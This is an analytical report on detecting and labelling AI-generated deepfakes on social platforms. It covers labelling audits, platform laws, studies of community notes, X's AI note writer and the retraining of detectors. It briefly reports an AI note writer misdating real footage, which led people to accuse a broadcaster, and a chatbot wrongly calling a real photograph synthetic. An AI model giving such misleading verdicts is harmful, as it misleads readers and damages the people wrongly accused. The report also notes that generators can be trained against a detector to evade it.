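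On 20 November 2026, TikTok announced the gradual worldwide launch of its likeness tool, which lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent. YouTube has a similar tool for creators. These tools rely on the judgment of the person shown, who often has better evidence than any detector because people usually know whether they said or did what a video shows. But that person also has an interest in the outcome. A politician could report an embarrassing but authentic recording, so the platform still needs its own way to check. The tool also can't find fakes that don't imitate a particular person, such as the Pentagon picture or the ruined buildings in Haifa.

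### How often platforms label synthetic uploads

Researchers can test automatic labels by uploading files they know are AI-generated. Indicator did this in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos made with its in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own generators.

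Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It found that labelling depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload the file. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed.

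Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the latest test on 21 September 2026. They used ten generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them from a new account on each platform. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
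| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The rise in Instagram's labelling rate is too large to be explained by the choice of files. In September it labelled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. If it had still been missing six files in seven, it would have been very unlikely to label all five.

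Many of the remaining misses don't look technically hard to catch. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both had the C2PA metadata that TikTok says it reads. X labelled both OpenAI files but missed both files from CapCut, a tool that belongs to TikTok's owner and also adds C2PA metadata. YouTube missed a Grok video with C2PA metadata but labelled a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark. YouTube's new detection system may have caught the Luma video.

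Uploads like these are the easy case, because nobody has tried to remove the marks. To study posts already in circulation, the same researchers collected 10,722 in late August, using 15 general search words, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five about AI. Three of the researchers examined a sample of 500 posts. Among the 400 found with the general words, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes that a viewer could take for authentic. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 percent, had an AI label, including labels the creators added themselves. With only 43 deepfakes, the true rate for such searches could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 48 percent. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of about 160,000 views.

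As in research on notes, the researchers could count only the fakes they recognised. But labels can reveal some of the fakes they missed. Five posts had an AI label even though the researchers found no clear sign of AI in them. Unless those labels were wrong, either the creator had disclosed the use of AI or software had detected something that three attentive people could not see.

By contrast, the platforms' own reports to the European Union rarely record labels. Large platforms have to submit a statement to a public database when they restrict a post. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, counted 153 million statements about synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 85 percent reported a removal, 12 percent a demotion and less than 1 percent a label. In 98 percent of cases, the platform acted on its own initiative rather than in response to a report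 from a user or official flagger.

Facebook and Instagram submitted 98 percent of the statements, so the figures mostly describe Meta. The category records that the content was synthetic, but Meta may have removed it for another reason. Platforms also may not report routine AI labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and YouTube don't seem to use the category, so the database can't show how often they act on synthetic media.

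### Tip lines and specialists

Notes and public labels don't reach private chats, where platforms often can't read the messages, so tip lines rely on people to forward what they receive. Cofacts, a volunteer project in Taiwan, runs a chatbot on the messaging app LINE. When someone forwards a suspicious message, the software looks for a match in a database of earlier ones and returns any reply a volunteer has already written. If it finds none, the person can add the message to a public list for volunteers to research. The software only checks whether two messages are alike, much as image matching does for notes. Unlike notes, the replies don't have to pass a bridging algorithm before people see them.

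The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which an alliance of Indian fact-checkers launched in 2024, focuses on synthetic media. People send it audio or video through WhatsApp. Its staff look for the original footage, run the file through several detectors and consult forensic specialists on hard cases, then publish an assessment. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes cases from journalists and fact-checkers to volunteer specialists.

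One of the force's cases began in April 2023, when two recordings surfaced in which an Indian state minister seemed to criticise colleagues. The minister said they were fabricated. A news outlet sent both to the force, and several teams of specialists analysed them separately. By July they had concluded that the second recording was authentic, but they could not determine whether the first was. A detector would have scored each recording within seconds, but readers would have had little reason to believe the scores. Analysis that takes weeks is too slow for a hoax like the Pentagon picture, but it makes more sense for a recording that people will argue about for months, especially when the person in it has a motive to call it fake.

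Social media platforms make this work harder by removing evidence of where a file came from. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files again from the platforms, most of the original provenance signals were gone. Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own companies' marks, so a tip line should try those tools even on copies saved from social media.

### What the law requires of platforms

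European law divides the work between the companies that make AI tools, the people who use them and the platforms that spread the results. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Systems already on the market had until the start of December to comply. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it visibly. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, and they may account for much of what appears on social media.

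These rules bind a platform only when it provides a generator or uses one itself, although The Next Web described them as a duty on platforms to label AI-generated content. The main law for platforms is the Digital Services Act, which applies to all online services but puts its strictest duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce serious risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, together with an easy way for users to indicate such content. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that this is an expectation, not a direct obligation, and that the act doesn't specify which detection methods to use or how to handle wrong labels.

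The act also covers realistic fakes made without AI, such as those made with ordinary editing software or footage from a game. Metadata from AI tools won't identify these fakes, so a platform that relies only on that metadata will miss them. The act's definition excludes miscaptioned media because nobody has generated or altered them.

India and China give platforms more specific instructions. Rules that India adopted in February 2026 require large platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content they confirm is synthetic. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check a file's metadata for AI marks and label the file according to three levels of certainty. If the metadata shows that AI made the file, the label must say so. If only the uploader says so, the label describes the file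 as possibly AI-generated. If neither the metadata nor the uploader indicates AI use but the platform finds other traces of it, the label describes the file as suspected of being AI-generated.

Unlike a plain "AI" label, the Chinese scheme shows readers how strong the evidence is. But it also publishes detectors' uncertain results, and some detectors tested on pictures from X wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the authentic ones. Labelling an authentic news photograph "suspected" could do as much damage as failing to label a fake.

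## Do labels and notes change what people share and believe?

Software can apply an AI label without any information about the event in the picture, while a community note needs evidence about the event, or at least about where the picture came from.

This makes labels much easier to produce, but a label can be correct without correcting the false claim. If Meta had put a plain AI label on the Haifa video, viewers would have learned that the footage was not real, but they could still have believed that the city looked like that and taken the video as an illustration of real news. A note could have added that the "news outlet" was an account run from the Philippines. An AI label is also correct on an AI-generated illustration of a true claim, but readers may mistake it for a warning.

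Researchers have mostly studied notes by measuring sharing on X, and labels by asking survey participants what they believe, so the findings are hard to compare directly.

### Sharing after a note appears

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how far the post would have spread without it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023. Of these, 6,757 received a Helpful note. For each noted post, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the control's reposts, likes, replies and views closely matched the real post's until its note appeared.

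Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than their controls, 44.1 percent fewer likes, 21.9 percent fewer replies and 13.5 percent fewer views.

Posts whose notes succeed may be more obviously false, so interest in them might have faded sooner anyway. But the estimates changed little when the researchers used only controls whose notes had scored well. The timing of the drop in reposts is also hard to explain unless readers were reacting to the notes. In 2023, Twitter usually took about an hour to display a note after the algorithm had rated it Helpful, and reposts didn't fall meaningfully until that hour had passed.

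Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) dealt with the same worry in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* by comparing posts whose notes scored just above or just below the 0.40 threshold for displaying a note. The 575 posts whose notes had just passed received 49.1 percent fewer retweets than the 711 whose notes had just failed.

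The largest study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), covers 237,180 English posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The researchers matched posts that had a visible note with posts that did not but were similar in topic, author's follower count and other details. They then compared how reposting changed in the two groups once the note appeared. Notes reduced reposts by an average of 61.2 percent over the following 12 hours.

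This is higher than the 46.1 percent that Slaughter and colleagues found, but the effect seems to have grown over time. An earlier version of the larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), estimated the reduction at about 25 percent in the first month and 70 percent in the last. Slaughter and colleagues report that, for the four months both teams covered, the other team's estimates were between 45.6 and 55.2 percent, close to their own.

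X's recommendation algorithm does not penalise posts for having a note, according to Chuai and colleagues, so the drop came from readers' own choices. Left-leaning and right-leaning users responded almost identically. The drop was 68.2 percent among people who had never interacted with the post's author and 58.6 percent among those who had. Notes may therefore be least effective against a synthetic video from a public figure with a loyal audience.

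Neither team reports a separate result for synthetic media. The closest evidence comes from Slaughter and colleagues, who found that notes had some of their largest effects when the note's writer had selected altered media as a reason for the note. That category includes edited photographs, and the researchers warn that other features of the posts could explain the pattern. They also found a larger drop in reposts for posts with a single image (50.7 percent) or video (45.6 percent) than for text alone (37.9 percent).

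The 2026 article is inconsistent about how notes affect posts with media. Its results section describes a smaller effect on these posts than on others, while its discussion section describes a larger one. The 2024 version reported a larger effect, at 64.4 percent with media and 53.9 percent without. Notes probably work at least as well on images and video as on text, but all of this data predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026.

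Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of deletion were 94.3 percent higher for posts whose notes had passed the threshold. In the 2024 version of their study, authors had deleted 9.8 percent of posts without a visible note, and raising the odds by that much would bring the share to about 17 percent. Account suspensions didn't rise similarly, so X's own enforcement doesn't explain the result. *The most effective online fact-checkers?* (University of Rochester) reports a smaller estimate from a separate study, where posts with public notes were 32 percent more likely to be deleted. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (INFORMS, 2026) attributes such retractions to reputational pressure. Deleting a post doesn't remove copies of a fake that other people have uploaded separately.

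### How delay shrinks the effect

A note can affect only the sharing that is still to come when it appears:

cut in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × cut after the note appears

The next table applies this to the two main estimates.

| Reposts already made when the note appears | Total cut if later reposts fall by 46% | Total cut if later reposts fall by 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 49% |
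| 50% | 23% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% | 12% |
| 95% | 2% | 3% |

Slaughter and colleagues measured a total reduction in reposts of 11.6 percent, and Chuai and colleagues measured 14.9 percent. Dividing each total by the reduction after the note appeared suggests that, in both studies, only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come at that point. The two teams disagree about how strongly readers react to a note, but their data imply that notes arrive almost equally late.

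The average delay before a note appears can understate how much notes reduce total sharing. Renault and colleagues found that a typical post had achieved almost 80 percent of its reach by the average time a note appeared, which implies a total cut of about 10 percent. Their estimate was higher, at 16 percent, because notes appeared faster on highly visible posts. The 2026 study found a similar pattern. Its total cut was 14.9 percent for the average post, but notes prevented about 19 percent of all reposts (430 of an expected 2,222 per post), so the cut must have been larger on the most shared posts.

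Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts they studied into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared. Total reposts fell by 24.9 percent in the fastest group, where notes appeared within 12 hours, and by 0.1 percent in the slowest, where they took at least 47 hours. Notes there seem to have drawn attention to old posts. Later views rose by 13.6 percent and replies by 27 percent, although likes still fell.

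Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3 percent. This is an extrapolation, since only about 5 percent of the notes in their data appeared within four hours. Readers might also react differently to a very early note, before any news organisation has reported on the claim.

Delay helps explain an earlier result that seems to contradict these findings. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared posts from before and after Twitter made notes visible to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. They found no evidence that either step reduced retweets or likes of misleading posts.

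That study looked at misleading posts in general, and most of them never had a visible note. In the 2026 data, only 15 percent of posts with a proposed note displayed one. If notes cut total reposts by 14.9 percent on those posts and had no effect on the rest, the average cut across all posts with a proposed note would be about 2 percent. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss an effect that small, especially in the early months, when notes had a weaker effect.

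The roll-out study also compared posts with and without visible notes, and again found no reduction. Renault and colleagues object that it used each post's final totals, which include activity from before the note appeared. The results are therefore compatible. Notes strongly change what readers do with a post but so far have barely changed how far misleading posts spread overall.

Repost counts alone understate the effect of notes, because people keep viewing a post after most of the sharing is over. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues imply that about a third of all views, counted up to 48 hours after the note appeared, came while a Helpful note was on display. Those viewers saw the correction even if the post kept spreading.

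In interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), participants also said that notes often appear too late to limit the spread of misinformation, particularly on polarised topics. They valued notes for small or uncontroversial claims and wanted experts to handle the serious ones. Their opinions are informed, but they also have a professional interest in that division of labour.

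### What people believe

A drop in reposts doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may believe a post but not want others to see them endorsing it. In experiments, researchers can ask people directly what they believe.

*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which the team ran at the University of Amsterdam in April 2025. The researchers used Grok to make ten realistic images, five exaggerating the effects of climate change and five supporting false stories about immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another refugees camping in a public park. Each of 1,018 Dutch adults saw one image in a mock social media post, with either no label or a label attributed to AI, independent fact-checkers or other readers. Participants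 then rated the image's credibility and their belief in the claim from 1 to 7.

| Label on the post | Credibility of the image | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The differences for all three labels were in the expected direction, but they were small enough to be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that labels do nothing, because participants mostly doubted the claims even without a label, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment was not large enough to detect small effects reliably.

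The results also differed by topic. For immigration, the community note reduced average belief from 3.31 to 2.56, a statistically significant difference. It reduced the image's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views. For climate change, no label had a clear effect. The immigration result is one of many comparisons in the study, so it needs replication. The Amsterdam team also discusses Jia and colleagues (2022), who found that notes on text posts about Covid-19 were particularly ineffective for people on the American right.

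The experiment tested a narrower choice than the one platforms face, because all three labels carried the same message, that the photo was made with AI and the claim was misleading. AI labels on real platforms usually leave out the warning about the claim, so they may have less effect than the one in the experiment. The experiment's note also lacked the specific reason and source that real notes usually give, which may make real notes more effective.

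In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) call labels that describe how content was made "process-based." According to Weikmann and colleagues, earlier work led by Wittenberg found that these labels reduce the credibility of false content less than other labels do.

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested whether people trust a fact-check more when it explains the problem. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some of them misleading. The misleading posts carried either a bare warning, attributed to experts or to the community, or a note explaining why the post was misleading. People across the political spectrum trusted the notes more than the warnings, mainly because of the explanation and not because other users had written it. The notes also helped them identify misleading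 posts. This fits the Amsterdam result, in which changing only the source of the correction made little difference.

The best format may also depend on whether the rumour is positive or negative. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Kankham and Hou in which both notes and links to related news articles made people less likely to believe misleading information. For positive rumours, notes were better at reducing belief and willingness to share, while articles were better for negative ones. A fake explosion is a negative rumour, so a link to news coverage might work better than a note, if there is any coverage yet.

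### Side effects on everything else

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled posts. If a platform labels some false posts, readers may assume it has checked the rest. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, found signs of it. When AI-generated images carried labels, participants more often believed misleading claims illustrated with unlabeled, human-made images.

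This matters because AI-generated images made up only 16.3 percent of the images with notes in the CONVEX data from X, and platforms had labelled only about a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. If both figures applied to the same set of misleading images, about 5 percent would carry an AI label, or one for every 18 without. Assuming equal views, labels would have no net benefit if they increased belief in each unlabelled image by just one-eighteenth as much as they reduced belief in each labelled one. This is only a rough illustration because the figures come from different platforms and samples.

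Labelling more synthetic images would improve that ratio, but miscaptioned photographs would still go unlabelled. Notes might also produce an implied truth effect, since most misleading posts don't get a note. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this with their data.

Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In the same study of AI labels, participants were less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that people in the United States and Britain doubted headlines with an AI label even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the headlines without human help. More specific labels might help, such as one saying that someone used AI to sharpen a photograph.

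The finding about human-written headlines is the closest of these results to a case where a detector wrongly labels authentic media. It suggests that a wrong label on an authentic news photograph would make it somewhat less credible, although the result may not apply to photographs. YouTube lets creators remove some wrong labels, but people shown in someone else's footage can't remove them.

A mistaken note could do more damage than a mistaken label because it gives readers a specific reason to reject what they see. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the draft note that misdated MSNBC's protest footage led people to publicly accuse the broadcaster of manipulation. The AI account that wrote the note later posted a correction.

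## Can the combined system keep up as generative models improve?

Notes on AI-generated images have become more common every year, but that doesn't show that they are keeping up with the images. The noted posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X included 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025.

### Counting notes and counting fakes

The monthly number of notes on AI-generated media tended to jump when a new generator was released to the public, from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in August 2024 to the video models Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 in autumn 2025. Notes on edited media stayed fairly level, so contributors were not simply writing more notes on all images and videos.

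This is still a correlation, and it covers only what people noticed. Two other things could explain part of the rise. Chrysidis and colleagues could collect only posts that still existed, and older posts have had longer to disappear, which makes the early years look smaller. The first AI note writers also started in September 2025, shortly before the jump in notes on synthetic video. They choose the "manipulated media" tag about three times as often as people do, so they may account for some of the jump.

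Data from the generators are a better guide to the total. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, crawled Sora's public feed for 54 days and tracked a counter on the video company HeyGen's website for 90. They added the results to figures published by six other providers and got about 6.2 billion AI-generated videos a year. Because many providers publish nothing, their estimate for 2026 ranges from 6.2 to 9.5 billion. It excludes images and edits to existing footage.

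Generative models produce at least 17 million videos a day, while X's largest feed for AI note writers takes in about 24,000 posts a day on all subjects. Comparing the two numbers doesn't give a coverage rate, because many of the videos never reach a public feed and many of those that do don't mislead anyone. But there are still far too many videos for people to check each one.

About three-fifths of the 6.2 billion videos came from Grok Imagine, which belongs to the company that runs X. X could recognise many of them from its own records or watermarks, without a detector or a volunteer. Google's SynthID watermark was on more than 100 billion items by May 2026, according to a Google DeepMind figure given in *Dream machine* (2026), a book on AI and the creative economy. Generators that add watermarks do so automatically, so this part of the system grows with their output, but it misses content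 from tools that add none.

Coignion and colleagues use a scenario they call deliberately modest, in which the number of videos doubles in each of the next three years. If misleading videos grew at the same rate, the number of notes on them would have to double every year to keep coverage steady. The total number of Helpful notes on X grew by 86 percent in about a year, but mostly because X added machine writers. Repeating that growth would take many more ratings.

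### Ratings are the scarce input

During 28 days in June 2026, X's Community Writer drafted notes about 239,850 times and submitted them 40,050 times, and 3,637 of those submissions produced a Helpful note. That is roughly 8,600 drafts, 1,400 submissions and 130 successful submissions per day. The totals combine the feeds and queues listed in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, and they count some posts more than once because the software returns to posts for retries and revisions.

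The software's own filters stopped five of every six drafts before any volunteer saw them. Some of those drafts were surely bad, but X could not have had them all rated anyway. The 40,050 submitted drafts used 22 percent of all the ratings contributors gave that month. At the same number of ratings each, all 239,850 drafts would have used 132 percent, leaving nothing for notes by people or by other AI note writers.

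Many notes already receive too few ratings. Among those that ended the period at Needs More Ratings, 54 percent had fewer than ten ratings, which is about the minimum for Helpful status. The other 46 percent had at least ten and still did not reach that status, so more ratings would not be enough for every note.

Better note-writing software would not remove this limit. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies what information a post lacks, searches for it and drafts a note. The system produced notes for 99 percent of 488 test posts, and human evaluators preferred them to Helpful notes written by people in 69 percent of comparisons. Yet about 92 percent of the existing notes in the paper's dataset were stuck at Needs More Ratings. The researchers tested only political posts and excluded those that depended on an image or video, so the system may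 do worse on synthetic media.

X can try to make rating notes more rewarding. Miller and colleagues calculate that a rating on one of the Community Writer's notes has a 29 percent chance of going to a note that becomes Helpful, compared with 17 percent for notes by X's top human writers. They suggest that volunteers who see results will stay longer, which is plausible, but they offer no data on this.

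### Acting early or waiting for doubt

An AI note writer can start sooner if it accepts weaker evidence that a post needs a note. X's four feeds, which range from Small (several requests) to XXL (one indirect sign of doubt), show the downside of doing so.

| | Small | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of posts (minutes) | 604 | 597 | 529 | 185 |
| Share of all posts with a Helpful human note that appeared in the feed | 24.3% | 52.5% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
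| Drafts per Helpful note | 34 | 42 | 51 | 81 |
| Submissions per Helpful note | 9.6 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 9.5 |

The XXL feed has almost four times as many posts as the XL feed, but its coverage of posts that people successfully noted is only three percentage points higher. Its main advantage is that its median post is nearly six hours younger, so more of the post's sharing is still to come.

When the Community Writer acts early, it writes more than twice as many drafts per Helpful note as when it waits for the Small feed, but it submits no more of them. Its filters are stricter on the larger feeds, so computers do most of the extra work and volunteers do little. The loss of coverage is a bigger drawback, because the first filter removes about a quarter of the XXL posts that earned a Helpful human note. Some of these posts get another chance if enough users later ask for a note.

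Acting early also risks having nothing to cite. In June, the Community Writer retried very new posts after a 45-minute wait, and these second attempts produced only 58 Helpful notes, about two a day. Forty-five minutes may be too short for an official or a journalist to respond, or the posts may have been poor candidates to begin with.

Automated detection could greatly speed up the checking of synthetic video. In the CONVEX data, the median wait for a first note was 11.3 hours, so software that started after three hours could save about eight hours. But a convincing fake may take much longer than the average post to enter any feed, because someone has to doubt it first.

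A detector could raise that first doubt. If one image in a hundred were synthetic, the best vision-language model tested on circulating images would be right about 28 percent of the time when it flagged one. That is too unreliable for a label, but it might be good enough to decide which posts an AI note writer should research, since the writer can decline to write a note if it finds no evidence. Miller and colleagues describe no such signal in X's feeds. A detector would also flag a lot of harmless AI art, so X would still need to judge whether each post misleads anyone.

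### Retraining detectors on what people have caught

All six detectors tested on pictures from X caught a smaller share of synthetic images as generators changed. Chrysidis and colleagues call for repeated retraining and designed their data collection to run on each new release of community notes. In the combined system, contributors identify new fakes, developers use those posts to retrain a detector, and the detector helps contributors find more.

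Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) used notes that mentioned AI to collect images for a dataset, but its purpose was to separate satire and art from misinformation, not to keep a detector current. Meta continually retrains its detector, partly on users' comments.

The most informative test used fact-checking articles instead of notes. For *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) retrieved 3,841 articles and used AI models to pick out the synthetic images discussed in the articles, which gave 2,884 images from 2025. They also made 5,439 images with 19 recent generators. For authentic examples, they matched the fakes with similar pictures from news outlets and those outlets' social media accounts.

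They then retrained RINE and SPAI, two of the detectors tested on pictures from X, starting from versions that earlier researchers had adapted to social media. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 8.01 percentage points for RINE, to 80.53 percent, and by 9.14 points for SPAI, to 84.59 percent. The next table shows what each kind of training data contributed for RINE.

| New training data | Average of nine benchmarks | Images from recent generators | Images from social media |
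|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.52% | 71.74% | 81.49% |
| Fact-checked images | 77.76% | 78.62% | 85.14% |
| Images made for the purpose | 78.42% | 91.23% | 78.98% |
| Both | 80.53% | 92.13% | 82.50% |

Images that people had spotted in circulation helped with both tasks, but the researchers' own samples helped far more with recent generators. Used alone, those samples made RINE slightly worse on social media images, probably because they had never been compressed, cropped or reposted. A platform would want both kinds of image, and it could get its own samples without a crowd. Pantsios and colleagues used at most 305 images per generator, most of them from a paid service.

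Retraining can also make a detector less accurate on older data. Retraining RINE on the new images alone lowered its accuracy on one difficult older benchmark from 79.60 to 66.24 percent. Mixing in 5 percent of the older training data raised it to 78.58 percent.

The gains partly carried over to generators that RINE had not yet seen. In a simulation with four updates during 2025, the first update used only data up to March but still raised accuracy by 12.90 points on images from Gemini 3 Pro and by 25.81 points on images from FLUX.2, both released that November. The test had only about 31 synthetic images per generator, so the exact figures are unreliable. Average performance dipped slightly after the third update. The nine benchmarks also don't include the CONVEX pictures, on which an older version of RINE had fallen to 54 percent, so it is unknown how much of that loss retraining would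 recover.

Notes are a slow source of training labels. The median time to the first note on an AI-generated image is 11.7 hours, and X releases note statuses after a further 48 hours. Collecting enough examples takes longer still, because the 2,884 fact-checked images amount to about 240 a month for all generators together. But even a small batch helps. RINE's average accuracy rose by 3.35 points with a tenth of the new training data.

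Fakes that nobody noticed are a harder problem. They are missing from the synthetic examples, and if developers take authentic examples from posts without notes, some of the best fakes will be labelled authentic. Retraining would then teach the detector to classify them as real. Pantsios and colleagues reduced this risk by using news outlets' pictures as the authentic examples, but a detector trained that way may learn to treat anything that looks like professional photography as real.

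Unnoticed fakes also make it harder for a platform to tell when its detector needs retraining. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a laboratory system that retrains its detector whenever accuracy on new images drops below 90 percent. The researchers could use that trigger because they knew which images were synthetic. A platform can measure its detector's accuracy only on images whose origin it has established some other way.

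Finally, the labels may come from a model. Pantsios and colleagues manually checked a sample of their automatically selected images and found that 91.95 percent were AI-generated. Some of the others were real photographs reused out of context, and training on these as synthetic teaches a detector to flag authentic news pictures. Notes could introduce the same error through a chatbot. If Grok wrongly labels a photograph as synthetic and a contributor cites it in a note, a detector retrained on that note would then seem to confirm Grok's answer. This risk has grown now that X's own AI writes more than half of Helpful notes. Developers could limit it by training only on images with independent evidence, such as a watermark or the creator's admission, though that would leave them with fewer examples.

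Even if the combined system is well run, developers can train generators to evade its detector. Pantsios and colleagues mention an image generator whose developers used a detector's score as a reward during training. Anyone with access to a retrained detector could do the same, so publishing it helps both researchers and forgers.

### Publishing on less evidence

If ratings are scarce, one option is to act on them sooner, as Laprevotte's proposed rule for publishing notes by precedent would do. The rule summarises a note with four numbers for each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters.

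To pass, a note must match or beat at least five published notes on all eight numbers, and no note that X rated Not Helpful may match or beat it on all eight. These earlier notes can be about any subject. The new note also needs support equal to at least about eight typical ratings, and it must still pass after the software adds one imaginary, strongly negative rating to either side.

In the replay of past notes, this rule would have increased the number of published notes by 39.2 percent if X had used it alongside its existing system. The extra notes had a median of 50 ratings, so the rule mostly adds notes that people had already rated many times and does little for the large group with fewer than ten ratings.

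Among randomly sampled raters who gave a clear verdict, 85.8 percent found the extra notes helpful, compared with 90.8 percent for X's published notes as a whole. Rechecking each note until its status locks would close this gap, but more than a third of the extra notes would appear and later disappear. A reader who saw a correction disappear might well conclude that the fake was real.

Publishing on less evidence appears to make notes harder to remove but easier for organised groups to push to publication. When Laprevotte simulated attacks by established accounts, one account could remove 5.6 percent of the published notes it targeted, down from 24.4 percent under X's core algorithm alone. But five accounts could push 17.7 percent of targeted undecided notes to publication, up from 4.0 percent. A stricter version lowered that to 11.9 percent, but added only 19,927 notes instead of 35,945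 and cut the median gain in speed from 0.9 hours to about ten minutes. The channels that Columbia Journalism Review found urging followers to vote notes down could also ask for votes in favour of a note that calls a real photograph fake.

### Learning more from each rating

A second option is to give more weight to informative raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater to the bridging algorithm:

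predicted rating = μ + i_u + (ρ_u × i_n) + (f_u × f_n)

The other terms are the same as before. The new term, ρ_u, is high for people whose past ratings closely followed the note scores after the software adjusted for their generosity and viewpoint. It is near 1 for a typical rater. The least informative 1 percent of raters counted less than half as much as they do in the standard model, and the most informative 1 percent counted at least 1.45 times as much.

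The researchers tested this on notes from October 2024. They estimated each note's score from a limited number of ratings and compared it with a later estimate based on more ratings. The new method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to be as accurate as the standard one. If the same reduction applied to publication, which they did not test, a note that now needs 20 ratings would need about 15.

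The real gain may be smaller. The standard model in the test counts all raters equally, whereas X already filters out some unreliable ones. The test also covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, so it provides little evidence about obscure posts. The researchers judged each method against its own later estimate, so a method that quickly settled on a wrong answer would have looked efficient. They also ran simulations in which they knew the right answers, and the new method did better in those when some raters were bad.

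It gives up some protection for people who are right when most others are wrong, such as raters who spot a mistake by a chatbot that both sides trust.

### Using one decision many times

Matching copies of an image or video saves the most ratings when it works. If the same fake is on 50 posts and each note needs about ten ratings, separate notes would need about 500 ratings, while one matched note would need about ten. Meta saves fewer ratings than this because it also asks contributors whether the note fits the copies.

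There is little evidence on how well matching works in practice. ProPublica found that the median wait for a note on false posts about the Israel–Hamas war fell to just over five hours in early November 2023, after X improved its system, including its media matching. An earlier Bloomberg analysis had found a wait of about seven hours. The two analyses covered different posts, so the difference can't be credited to matching alone.

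Twitter set its image matching to miss some copies rather than put notes on the wrong pictures, Popular Science reported, and as generators improve, that choice will leave more fakes without notes. Whoever made the Pentagon picture relied on people sharing the same file, which software can match. Today, someone could make a different picture of the same imaginary explosion for every account, and each picture would need its own note. Software could instead match posts by their claim, but it might then attach a note about a fake to an authentic photograph of a real event.

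### Sending people only the disputed items

Software could also settle the easy cases and leave the rest to people. In the pooling experiments described earlier, a second person had to judge only the 22 to 49 percent of cases where the first person and the machine disagreed.

X already chooses which posts and notes get human attention, but it does so by predicted success rather than by disagreement. The models that pick posts and withdraw weak notes both learned from past ratings, so they may pass over a new kind of fake that raters have rarely seen.

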